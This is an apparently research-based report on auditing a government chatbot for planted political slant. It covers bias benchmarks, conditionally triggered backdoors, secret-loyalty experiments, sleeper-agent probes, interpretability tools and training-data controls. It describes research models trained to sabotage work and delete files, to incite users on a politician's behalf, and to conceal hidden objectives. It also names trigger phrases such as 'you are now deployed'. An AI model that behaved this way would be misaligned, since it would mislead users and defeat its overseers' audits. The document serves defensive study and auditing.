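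*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, argues that a chatbot is not necessarily biased just because its users move towards one candidate, since they may have heard a good argument. The movement is suspect if the chatbot manipulated them, for instance by omitting key information. By that standard, a tester should examine what the answers contain as well as how users' preferences change.

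A version comparison avoids much of this dispute. Suppose a judge's idea of a fair answer is off by some amount b. The judge's scores for both versions contain the same error, so it cancels:

$$(S_{\text{new}} + b) - (S_{\text{old}} + b) = S_{\text{new}} - S_{\text{old}}$$

A landlord and a tenant can disagree about what a fair answer would be and still agree that the new version of the model favours landlords more than the old one did.

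The judge's errors cancel out when the two versions are compared only if it treats both alike. If the update also makes answers longer, and the judge tends to rate long answers as more balanced, part of the measured change will come from the judge. The comparison also cannot show which version is fairer. The shift might correct an old slant, but someone at the ministry would have to defend that view through ordinary political argument.

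### How many answers it takes

The number of answers depends mostly on the size of the shift. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change at the 5 per cent significance level, each version has to supply about

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

answers, where p₁ and p₂ are the true shares of slanted answers before and after. If the share rises from 10 to 15 per cent, the fraction is 0.2175 divided by 0.0025, or 87, and n is about 680.

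That is enough for one topic, but a tester who checks 100 topics this way should expect about five false alarms even if the update changed nothing. The simplest correction is to divide the 5 per cent by the number of topics and test each topic at 0.05 per cent. The 1.96 in the formula then becomes 3.48, and n rises to about 1,625.

| Change in the share of slanted answers | Answers per version, one topic | Answers per version for each of 100 topics |
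|---|---|---|
| 10% to 15% | 680 | 1,625 |
| 10% to 15%, with a judge who is wrong 15% of the time | 2,300 | 5,500 |
| 10% to 20% | 200 | 470 |
| 0.5% to 26% | 25 | 57 |

The effect in the last row is close to the one that 26 poisoned examples had on a small chatbot's answers about Joe Biden. An attack that strong would be easy to detect. It would take about 25 answers, or about 30 with an exact test, which suits such small counts better.

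The second row shows the effect of an unreliable judge. If the judge misclassifies 15 per cent of slanted answers and 15 per cent of fair ones, a true rise from 10 to 15 per cent looks like a rise from 22 to 25.5 per cent. The apparent shift is smaller, so the tester needs more than three times as many answers to detect it. Checking the judge carefully may take less work than collecting the extra answers.

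Testing 100 topics with 1,625 answers per topic from each of two versions takes 325,000 answers. A plan that needs fewer answers is to screen every topic with 680 answers per version, without correcting for multiple comparisons, then retest the flagged topics with new questions. The retest would remove most false alarms. But a real change would have to pass both tests, so the tester would miss more real changes unless the samples were larger.

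The formula also treats every answer as independent. Thirty-four answers to each of 20 questions make 680, but answers to the same question resemble one another. With a correlation of 0.1 between them, the 680 would provide only about as much information as 160 independent answers. Asking both versions of the model the same questions recovers part of the lost precision, and adding new questions helps more than repeating existing ones. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues allowed for similar clustering by topic in their study of how wording affects models, and 38 of their 40 effects remained significant.

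### Anthropic's even-handedness test

AI companies publish political tests that an agency could adapt. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes one with 1,350 pairs of requests, covering 150 topics and nine types of task, from essays to jokes. The two requests in each pair come from opposing sides, for example one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican healthcare policy. A Claude model grades the answers. The main score, even-handedness, is the share of pairs in which both answers are similarly deep, engaged and well supported. The test also measures how often answers acknowledge opposing views and how often the model refuses.

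In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 gave an even-handedness score of 98.3 per cent without a system prompt, compared with 94.9 per cent for the previous version. Refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 per cent. In October the company reported 99 per cent for three newer models, Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5. The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, could find no details of the number of prompt pairs, the grader or the margin of error behind that result (*Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It*, 2026). The site ran its own test of 36 pairs with a judge from outside Anthropic, which passed two Claude models on 34 to 36 pairs. A test this small cannot confirm a score of 99 per cent, because 34 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 82 to 98 per cent.

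The September scores compare model versions. If the 1,350 pairs are independent, the rise of 3.4 points is about five standard errors, far more than chance would produce. Anthropic attributes the rise to more equal treatment of requests for humorous political stories and for persuasion. Ordinary retraining can therefore produce a clear shift in a model's political behaviour.

An attack on one policy would barely change the overall score. Each topic has nine pairs, so an update that made all nine fail would lower the score by 0.67 points, from 98.3 to about 97.6. Anthropic cautions that results can vary between runs by more than the reported margins. The questions mostly concern American politics, so a ministry elsewhere would have to write its own questions.

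Previously published scores make a poor baseline. The system card notes that earlier models' results differ from those in previous cards because of routine changes to the evaluation. A tester should run both versions of the model through the same edition of the test, with the same grader.

### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic worded in five ways, from strongly liberal through neutral to strongly conservative. GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It checks whether the answer dismisses the user's view, amplifies the user's political language, presents political opinions as the model's own, covers only one side, or refuses without good reason.

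By this measure, GPT-5 was about 30 per cent less biased than OpenAI's earlier models. Strongly worded liberal questions reduced the objectivity of answers the most. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate good behaviour did not score zero, which is a practical reason to measure how much a model's score changes instead of how far it is from zero.

Of the five faults, only one-sided coverage describes how a poisoned model would answer the tenant's question about rent. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, argues that OpenAI never defines bias and mainly measures how the model behaves towards users. The Decoder notes that the framework is based on OpenAI's own definitions and was built mainly for American English. OpenAI also left out answers that use web search, so the test would need extending to cover a government chatbot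 that retrieves documents.

OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI found fault with 90 per cent of four chatbots' answers about elections. Both figures could be right, because OpenAI counted every response and few of them concern politics. Forum AI looked only at answers about elections, and it faulted an answer if it contained an inaccuracy or relied on a poorly chosen source.

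### What the makers have to gain

Anthropic and OpenAI have sold models to the US government, and a July 2025 executive order was meant to keep "woke" AI out of government use. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) noted it was unclear how companies could comply. A supplier can therefore benefit commercially from a good score on a bias test it designed itself.

The companies also train their models for the traits they measure. Anthropic rewards Claude in training for traits such as discussing politics objectively, and OpenAI designed its evaluation to help train its models as well as test them. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic also rewrote Claude's system prompt to promote neutrality. These efforts may well make Claude fairer, but they may also improve its scores on Anthropic's test more than they improve its behaviour elsewhere.

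Publishing a test offers some protection because others can rerun it. Anthropic published its questions and grading instructions, and in its first results Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 scored slightly higher than its own models. An agency should still choose its own questions and keep some of them secret from the supplier.

### Multiple-choice answers and ordinary prose

Multiple-choice tests are easy to score, but they can show a very different slant from the prose people normally read. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, describes a test by the design studio Convovo. The researchers required two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 American races, without hedging. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92 per cent of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97 per cent. OpenAI objected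 that the test used a developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

Researchers who asked for ordinary writing found much milder differences. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study of six models, 107 Swedish political issues and 77 writing tasks, such as analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts. GPT's texts were mostly neutral, and Grok was the only model that stood out significantly, particularly on migration, crime and gender. These results do not contradict Convovo, because the researchers studied a different country and did not ask the models how to vote. A forced choice can reveal a preference that a model rarely expresses when it can discuss both sides.

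The Swedish study's roughly 148,000 texts amount to about three per combination of model, issue and task, or 231 per model on each issue. If half of a model's texts on an issue leaned one way, comparing two versions of the model using that many texts from each could reliably detect a shift of about 13 percentage points, but not one of 5.

The most direct comparison of multiple-choice and open questions comes from POLI-SHIFT, a test framework built by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues. They used both formats to ask ten models about ten contentious topics in the US, the UK and Australia. Among the seven models with downloadable weights, a model's answers in the two formats fell on the same side of an issue in only 70.6 per cent of matched cases. An agency could use multiple choice as a quick first screen, but it should measure framing in the kind of answers the public gets.

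### When a model is the judge

Most of these tests rely on model judges because hundreds of thousands of answers are too many for people to read. Anthropic found that its Claude grader agreed with GPT-5 on 92 per cent of even-handedness judgements, while human graders in a similar test agreed on only 85 per cent. But two models can agree because they make the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, unlike the Claude grader, sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but never did what the user had asked. A judge with this flaw could pass a model that politely sidestepped one party's requests.

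Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used three model judges to sort open-ended answers as for, neutral or against. Any two judges chose the same category 70 to 78 per cent of the time for answers from the models with downloadable weights, but only 40 to 58 per cent of the time for answers from three commercial models. The lower agreement is a problem for agencies, which mostly buy commercial models.

Disagreement between judges affects some measurements less than others. The estimated effect of a question's wording on average stance differed by only about 0.09 points on a five-point scale between a single judge and the median of all three, but the share of matched answers that switched sides ranged from 7.8 to 20.5 per cent depending on the judge. Testers should therefore prefer average scores to counts of answers that cross a threshold, and use the same judges for both versions of the model.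 At least one judge should come from a company other than the model's supplier, and people should check a sample of answers from each version.

### The US evaluation of DeepSeek

Governments can run political tests themselves. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The center reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American reference models did. The department also promotes American AI, so it had an interest in the result, just as Anthropic and OpenAI have an interest in the results of their own tests.

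The evaluation compared rival suppliers' models and looked for narratives that its designers considered false or misleading. This method detects crude propaganda better than slanted framing, because an accurate answer that buried one of the ministry's estimates would contain no such narrative to count. The ministry could adapt the method by listing the main true claims that each side makes about the rent bill, then counting how often each version of the model includes them.

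### What a comparison can miss

Banerjee and Aarne expect standard evaluations to catch systematic ideological bias, but comparing the model before and after the update will miss a narrow slant on a topic that nobody chose to test. Testers can reduce this risk by adding each new bill to the list of test topics when parliament receives it, but an attacker may choose a subject that becomes controversial only later.

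Comparing a new version with the old one also won't reveal a slant that the old one already had. If the first model an agency bought was poisoned, its scores would stay steady at every update. The agency could compare the model with several from other suppliers, or with answers written by a panel from different parties, but it would then have to argue again about what a fair answer is.

Small changes can also accumulate. Reliably detecting a rise in the share of slanted answers from 10 to 12 per cent takes about 3,800 answers from each version, and a test with 680 from each has about a one in five chance of detecting it. Five updates that each added two percentage points would double the share to 20 per cent. Detecting that larger change would take only about 200 answers each from the latest version and the one that preceded all five updates, so the agency should keep an old reference version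 as well as the previous one.

The opposite problem is ordinary drift. Models change politically for reasons that have nothing to do with an attack, as Mythos 5.1 did. Similarly, Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.8 substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives in political discussions. The tester can subtract the general drift by measuring the same change on comparable bills:

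$$D = (p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}})_{\text{rent bill}} - (p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}})_{\text{other bills}}$$

If one-sided answers became five points more common on every bill, D is zero and the most likely cause is a general change in style. If the increase is only on the rent bill, D is five points and the ministry has a reason to inspect the training data. A slant that spreads to the other bills will make D too small, so the tester should also look at the raw changes. Even a large D does not prove an attack, because it can also have an innocent cause, such as new press releases among the documents the chatbot retrieves.

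Finally, a model's slant may also depend on the user's politics. In POLI-SHIFT, a model's stance moved towards the user's politics when the user's description included them. The average gap between answers to liberal and conservative users was 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna, on the same five-point scale. An update could widen this gap without moving the overall average if supporters of the rent cap got more favourable answers about it and opponents got less favourable ones. A tester whose prompts never mention the user's politics would not see this change.

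Political slant is harder to measure in chatbots that remember earlier conversations. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes an audit in which 160 ChatGPT users in five states asked the same election questions from their own accounts just before the 2026 midterm elections, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Language models from two companies rated the slant of each answer. A ministry could recruit volunteers in the same way, but they would be unlikely to trigger a slant that an attacker had tied to a rare phrase or an unusual situation.

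## Auditing a model for behaviour that appears only under certain conditions

A planted slant can depend on who is asking, or on something else in the conversation, as well as on the topic. Suppose an attacker has made the housing ministry's model stress the lost homes in answers about the rent bill only when the user seems to be an official drafting a briefing. Tenants, reporters and most testers would get ordinary answers, which would dilute the slant in the average just as questions on other topics do in a general test.

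Suppose that 2 per cent of the test conversations involve an official drafting a briefing, and that the model slants 70 per cent of its answers in those conversations and 10 per cent in the rest. It then slants 11.2 per cent of its answers overall, compared with 10 per cent for a clean model. A tester comparing only the overall shares would need about 10,300 answers from each version to detect the difference, but fewer than 20 from each if every test conversation involved an official drafting a briefing.

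Average audit scores can hide behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work done for Anthropic while behaving mostly normally elsewhere. They ran a version of Anthropic's usual audit on these three and two harmless models. The automated auditor's average scores and summary report exposed only one saboteur. A human auditor found the other two by reading the individual conversations with the most worrying scores, and classified all five models correctly within two hours. But the saboteurs deleted files and sometimes stated their goal outright, so their behaviour was far easier to recognise than a slanted answer about rent would be.

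### A secret loyalty to one politician

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (May 2026) tests how much auditors need to know to find such a behaviour. Lamerton and Roger used versions of Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters that incite users with extreme views on one politician's behalf. In 200 new conversations that met the condition, each model incited the user about 70 per cent of the time. When the conversation concerned a different politician, it did so at most once in 100.

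The audits were black-box audits, meaning that they used only the models' inputs and outputs. The fixed tests used five techniques, such as asking the model outright whom it served, writing the first words of its reply for it, or letting it write both sides of a conversation. A test succeeded if the model admitted the loyalty or acted on it. These are the best results that any technique achieved on the three models:

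| Level | What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | The condition, but not the politician | 0% |
| 4 | The politician, but not the condition | 17% |
| 5 | Both | 33% |

Knowing the politician helped more than knowing the condition, probably because the condition was not much use by itself. A tester who knows only the condition can pretend to be an angry extremist, but cannot ask for help with the politician's cause without knowing which politician to name.

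Each technique produced only 30 answers per model and level, so a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 11 per cent. Zero across all five techniques combined is still compatible with a rate of about 2 per cent. The 17 per cent result is 5 answers out of 30, with a confidence interval from 7 to 34 per cent, so the study doesn't establish which technique or model size gives auditors the best chance.

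Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, a program in which one model holds long test conversations with another. With 20 conversations per model at each level, Petri's scores for the two larger loyal models were close to those for untrained ones until the auditor was told both the politician and the condition. At that level, a manual check found the behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of conversations with the three loyal models. But the smallest untrained model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of its conversations, more than the loyal model of the same size. An auditor without an untrained copy for comparison could easily have concluded that this model had been trained to be loyal. The fixed tests did not have this problem, but they also needed manual checking, because only 71 of the 106 answers flagged by a model judge were flagged correctly.

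Detection was poor partly because the planted behaviour was unreliable. It appeared less often in Petri's conversations than in the matching ones written for the study. Three further models, trained on more diluted data, still showed the planted loyalty in 56 to 65 per cent of matching conversations. Even when given full information, Petri triggered it in only 3 of 20 conversations with one model and in none with the other two. Lamerton and Roger think a well-resourced attacker could make the behaviour more reliable. That would make it more useful to the attacker but also easier for an auditor to trigger.

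The extreme content also made the behaviour easier to recognise than a slanted summary of the rent bill would be. But an auditor would trigger the slant more easily, because many ordinary test questions concern housing and very few involve political violence.

In January 2026, Forethought guessed that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time, though it expected loyalties triggered by a password to be very hard to catch. The results from May suggest that a loyalty with a narrow condition can be hard to catch even without a password, at least for auditors who cannot search the training data.

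### What the condition costs the attacker

The loyal models learned from 60,237 training conversations. For comparison, Lamerton and Roger planted a simple backdoor in the 7-billion-weight model, which made it declare its love for the politician whenever a certain sentence appeared. The backdoor worked every time after fewer than 900 examples. The discussion of *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* includes a similar argument, that teaching a model to pursue someone's interests may take far more data than teaching it to link a trigger to a response.

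An outsider could hardly slip 60,000 conversations into a ministry's training set of 20,000. If training a flexible loyalty takes that many, the likely attackers are those who control the training, such as a contractor or the supplier. But the figure comes from one training method, and a more efficient one may exist.

An attacker can easily plant a backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase, but needs further access to insert the phrase into the right conversations, and doing so leaves text that an investigator could find. A backdoor trained on few examples may also be detectable without the trigger. With around 1,000 examples, the planted declaration appeared in as many as 21 per cent of conversations without the trigger.

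Neither figure applies directly to the rent bill. When the topic itself is the trigger, as in virtual prompt injection, a few dozen examples can be enough, so an attacker could slant the answers for everyone who asks about the bill with few examples. Restricting the slant to officials drafting briefings would presumably take more, but nobody has measured how many more.

### Looking inside the model

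A white-box audit also examines the model's weights or internal activity. Three kinds of method matter most here.

A **probe** is a simple test on a model's activations. Researchers choose a direction u that separates two kinds of activity, and score each input x by how far its activations h(x) point that way:

$$s(x) = h(x) \cdot u$$

The best-known result concerns a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally when its input gives the year as 2023 and harmfully when the year is 2024. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that such models pass standard safety tests because the trigger looks ordinary. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, MacDiarmid and colleagues showed in 2024 that a probe could pick out inputs that would set off the harmful behaviour. They built the probe without using the trigger or any examples of that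 behaviour.

This result is impressive, but a probe scores one input at a time, so it raises an alarm only when somebody enters the trigger. It is better suited to monitoring a service in use than to finding an unknown condition beforehand. The probes in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, needed even more information, because they learned from inputs already labelled as clean or triggered. Forethought lists as an open question whether any white-box method can reliably detect a password-triggered loyalty without the password. A probe for dangerous intentions might also miss a slanted answer about rent, since the model's internal activity when it chooses which estimate to put first may resemble its activity during ordinary writing.

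A **sparse autoencoder** breaks the activations down into parts that people can interpret. It is a second, smaller network that learns to approximate them as

$$h(x) \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where b is a constant, each d_i is a fixed direction called a feature, and f_i(x) is the strength of that feature. For any given token, nearly all the strengths are zero. Researchers label a feature by looking at the text that activates it most, and some features turn out to match recognisable subjects, such as government regulation. An auditor can then look for subjects that are active when they shouldn't be.

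The remaining method is to **compare the model before and after fine-tuning**. If a contractor delivers an adapter, the ministry already has the exact change in the weights, the product BA, but cannot read it. Researchers therefore run both versions on the same text and average the difference in their activations over its T tokens:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(h_{\text{new}}[t] - h_{\text{old}}[t]\right)$$

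Auditors can translate the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations into the words it makes more likely, or add it to the fine-tuned model's activations to exaggerate what the training taught. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) gave the results of these methods to an AI agent, which identified the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than agents that could only question the model.

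The traces are not always readable. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) gave models a preference for an animal by training them on number lists from a teacher model that already had that preference. When the researchers had created the teacher's preference by altering its activations, the comparison pointed to words such as "Cats" and "Eagle". When they had told the teacher to love the animal, the comparison produced mostly unrelated words, although the preference passed on about as well. Virtual prompt injection also uses answers from a model that has been told what to favour, but unlike number lists, those answers openly discuss the target topic, so they may leave clearer traces.

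*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026) describes a method that searches for the trigger itself. In a test, the model switched to repeating a hateful sentence when its input began with a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" as the most suspicious inputs. None of them set off the behaviour, but they would have given an auditor a good idea of what to try next.

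### Anthropic's hidden-objective exercise

In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit errors in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams of auditors who did not know the objective then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. Lamerton and Roger add that direct questioning never worked on this model under realistic conditions, but sparse autoencoders could recover the objective.

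A human team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that repeated the exercise many times. A single agent found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts, and often failed because it stuck to an early theory. Running many agents and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent. Interpretability tools, which help people read a model's internal activity, and a search of the training data were both key to winning. The exercise therefore supports giving auditors access to both the model's internals and its training data, and is weaker evidence for examining the internals alone. Anthropic developed the agents on the same model it tested them on, which may have inflated the results.

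### Tests on planted political views

White-box methods have been less successful across a wider range of models. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours, then trained it not to admit the behaviour. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. The agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time using only ordinary conversation.

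The best tools were black-box ones that used another model to write many varied inputs. Having the target continue varied raw text raised success to 58 per cent. White-box tools helped a little on some models but lowered success on those with the strongest training against confessing. One such tool, which pushed the model's activations towards honesty, cut success to 22.3 per cent, partly because the model began admitting to faults it did not have.

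Two of the 14 behaviours were political. One was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, which ordinary questioning often failed to bring out at all, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. The other was scepticism about AI regulation when the conversation turned to specific legislation, which is the closest anyone has come to the rent bill. For one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in the following number of runs:

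| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Access to the model's inside | Successful runs out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Yes | 8 |
| Activation oracle, a model that describes activations in words | Yes | 14 |
| Varied openings for the model's replies | No | 15 |
| Varied raw text to continue | No | 15 |

So white-box methods can expose a planted slant on one kind of policy, but this test was easier than a ministry's would be. The model had learned its view from documents describing it, whereas a poisoned fine-tuning set consists of examples that demonstrate the slant. Sheshadri and colleagues found models trained on demonstrations harder to audit. They had also used this behaviour while developing their tools. Because every model tested had a hidden behaviour and wrong guesses weren't penalised, the results don't show how often the agent would report a hidden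 behaviour in a clean model.

In a further case, the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. No white-box tool helped. Making the model write the user's messages as well as its own did help, because it repeatedly invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated these users with how it treated others, and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. A ministry could try the same method and look for a type of user who appears suspiciously often in questions about rent.

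In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to know something, such as that the user is a woman, but deny knowing it. Writing the first words of the model's reply was the best way to reveal this knowledge in two of their three settings, and white-box tools worked best in the third.

White-box methods have also found political slants that nobody is known to have planted. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns features for two models at once and separates out those that only one model has. With no predefined target, the method found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and one for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Strengthening or weakening the Qwen feature changed how much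 the model censored itself on sensitive Chinese subjects. Comparing different models in this way could reveal a slant that was already present in the first model an agency bought, which a comparison of successive versions would miss. But both slants are broad, and one about a single bill would leave a smaller trace in the model.

White-box methods remain largely untested on secret loyalties. 2vane's software project *LoyalLens* is meant to detect them without the trigger, and Forethought still lists white-box auditing among the defences that researchers need to try. No published test has combined the elements of the ministry's problem, in which a few dozen poisoned examples are mixed with thousands of honest ones and the slant is only in the framing.

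Access to the model is another obstacle. A ministry that fine-tunes an open model has both the original and the fine-tuned versions, so it can run any of these tests. A ministry that rents a commercial model cannot examine its weights. US guidance advises federal agencies against demanding weights from suppliers, so most of these agencies would have to rely on the supplier's own audit.

### Searching for the beneficiary and the condition

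An auditor without inside access can list plausible beneficiaries and conditions, test every pair, and look for one where the model behaves differently. Lamerton and Roger tried a small version of this on their 7-billion-parameter model, comparing the real beneficiary with four other politicians. When the auditor named both the politician and the condition, the fixed tests found loyalty in 18 per cent of answers for the real beneficiary and 4 to 8 per cent for the others. When the auditor named only the politician, Petri's scores did not differ meaningfully between the real beneficiary and the others.

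The work required grows with the product of the two lists' lengths. The table assumes that the right pair raises the share of slanted answers from 10 to 30 per cent, and that the auditor wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting this increase after correcting for the number of pairs. The lists of 25 and 2,000 beneficiaries match earlier estimates of who might want a secretly loyal model.

| Search | Pairs | Answers needed from each model |
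|---|---|---|
| 2,000 beneficiaries, 50 conditions | 100,000 | 26 million |
| 25 beneficiaries, 50 conditions | 1,250 | 230,000 |
| One bill, 50 conditions | 50 | 6,400 |
| One bill, 10 conditions | 10 | 1,000 |

The auditor needs answers from both the audited model and a clean one for comparison. Banerjee and Aarne also describe backdoors that stay dormant unless several triggers appear together, and 50 conditions make 1,225 possible pairs.

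Lamerton and Roger suggest ranking the suspects by how likely they are to attack, and discarding conditions that closely resemble one another. A housing ministry can narrow the search further because it cares about particular policies. It can measure whether the answers lean for or against the cap in the rent bill without guessing whether a slant would serve a landlords' association or an opposition party, so the search no longer needs a list of beneficiaries.

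The ministry could find most of the conditions worth testing in anonymised logs of the service, because a condition that never occurs in real conversations does no harm. These conditions include the user's occupation, language or region, the task, and whether the user has uploaded a document. How often a condition occurs is a poor guide to its importance, however. Requests from the minister's office may be one in 10,000, but they are the ones an attacker would most like to influence. The ministry could find conditions that nobody there had thought of by asking the model itself to invent users, or by using a white-box tool to look for suspicious features.

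The ministry could also test several conditions at once, for instance with a user who is an official, writes in a minority language and has uploaded an impact assessment. If the answers shift, it can test the conditions separately to find the cause. This saves a lot of work when any one condition is enough to trigger the slant, but it could miss the slant if another detail in the test suppresses it.

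## Controlling who can change the model

Audits can miss a slant that appears only under certain conditions, so an agency also needs controls that make a slant harder to plant and easier to trace and undo. Suppose parliament amends the rent bill, and the housing ministry's contractor proposes a new adapter to help the chatbot explain the changes. The training set would contain 17,000 past replies by ministry staff, 2,000 answers written by the contractor and 1,000 examples from a public dataset. The ministry can apply a control at each step between this proposal and the chatbot's first answer to a tenant.

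### Recording where the data came from

The ministry should first ask whether it needs the adapter. In *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, the software security non-profit OWASP recommends storing user-supplied information in a searchable database, because an operator can change it there without retraining the model. The same reasoning applies to the amendments, which the chatbot could retrieve from a page on the ministry's website.

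If the ministry does want the adapter, it needs to know where every training example came from. *AI Data Security* (2025), published by the US National Security Agency (NSA) and five partners, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recommends tracking this in a ledger that people can add to but not edit. It also recommends that whoever changes the data sign the new version. Banerjee and Aarne would also record which model generated each synthetic example, because a model can pass on a hidden preference through text that seems unrelated to that preference.

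These records make poisoned training data easier to trace. If a slant appears later, the ministry can retrain the adapter without the contractor's 2,000 answers and see whether the slant disappears. A contractor that expects this check has a reason not to slant its answers. But an accurate record of who wrote an answer does not show that the answer is fair, and a dishonest contractor could label its own answers as old ministry replies. The ministry can detect the false labels only if it has kept its own archive of replies.

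### Hashing and signing

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. Changing one word in one training example produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one. To sign a file f, its publisher combines the hash H(f) with a secret key to produce a signature σ. Anyone with the matching public key k can then check that

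$$\text{Verify}(k, H(f), \sigma) = \text{true}$$

The check succeeds only if someone with the secret key signed exactly that file.

Hashes expose any change made to data after they were computed. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy expired addresses and replace their content. According to estimates in the NSA guidance, enough addresses to poison a dataset often cost about $1,000, and as little as $60 for one collection of images. If the dataset's curator published a hash of each original item, the ministry's software can discard any item that no longer matches its hash. This check won't catch poison that was already in the data when the curator computed the hashes.

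The ministry can also hash its 17,000 replies before handing them over, then check that the contractor trained on unaltered copies. When the ministry approves an adapter, it can set its servers to load only a file with the approved hash. Banerjee and Aarne recommend repeating this check regularly while the model is in service, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. That would catch an employee who swaps the approved model for an altered copy.

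A valid signature proves who released a model, not that its training was clean. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), co-signed by agencies from seven other countries, warns that signature checks only compare a file with what its source published. A contractor can train an adapter on poisoned examples and then sign it with a genuine key.

The hashes also don't prove that the reviewed data produced the adapter. Repeating a training run rarely gives exactly the same weights, so the ministry cannot check this by retraining and comparing hashes. The easiest solution is for the ministry to run the training itself. The contractor then couldn't add examples after the review, although any slanted answers the reviewers missed would still be in the data.

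Another option is to save the weights after every training step, so that an auditor can rerun a few steps and check whether the recorded data produce roughly the recorded weights. Banerjee and Aarne expect this to create a severe storage problem for leading models. An adapter would need much less storage. Suppose it changes 200 weight matrices, with 65,536 new weights for each, and training takes 1,875 steps (three passes through 20,000 examples, 32 at a time). At two bytes per weight, the saved weights would take up about 49 gigabytes. Saving all the weights of a 70-billion-weight model at every step would take about 260 terabytes.

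### Separating the people who write, approve and deploy

No single person should be able to write a change, approve it and deploy it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people authorise each new model and that someone independent confirm that the deployed model is the one they authorised. At the ministry, the contractor might prepare the adapter, two officials from different departments approve it, and an operations team install it with credentials the contractor does not have.

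Requiring two signatures on each model file is a good defence against a lone insider, but only if the software enforces it. xAI said that in May 2025 an employee bypassed its review process for Grok's system prompt. The ministry's servers should therefore reject any file that lacks two valid signatures.

Separation works less well against people who can give orders to both approvers, such as a minister or a supplier's chief executive. One approver could therefore come from a body outside the minister's control, such as the national audit office. Honest approvers are also little use if they cannot recognise a slant. The ministry could test them by adding ten deliberately slanted answers to a copy of the training set. If they found only two, they would probably miss most real slanted answers too. Banerjee and Aarne suggest the same test for automatic data filters and call it canary testing.

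A log should record who approved each change, what tests they ran and how they expected the model to behave. To make tampering evident, the software can include the previous entry's hash in each new one:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \parallel e_i)$$

Here e_i is entry number i, h_i is the hash stored with it, and ∥ means joining two pieces of data. Altering an old entry changes every hash after it. Whoever runs the log could still recalculate the whole chain, so the ministry should regularly send the latest hash to an outside body. The log cannot stop a minister from ordering a change or someone from entering a false reason, such as "clearer wording", but it makes the order harder to hide from a later inquiry.

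### Testing before acceptance

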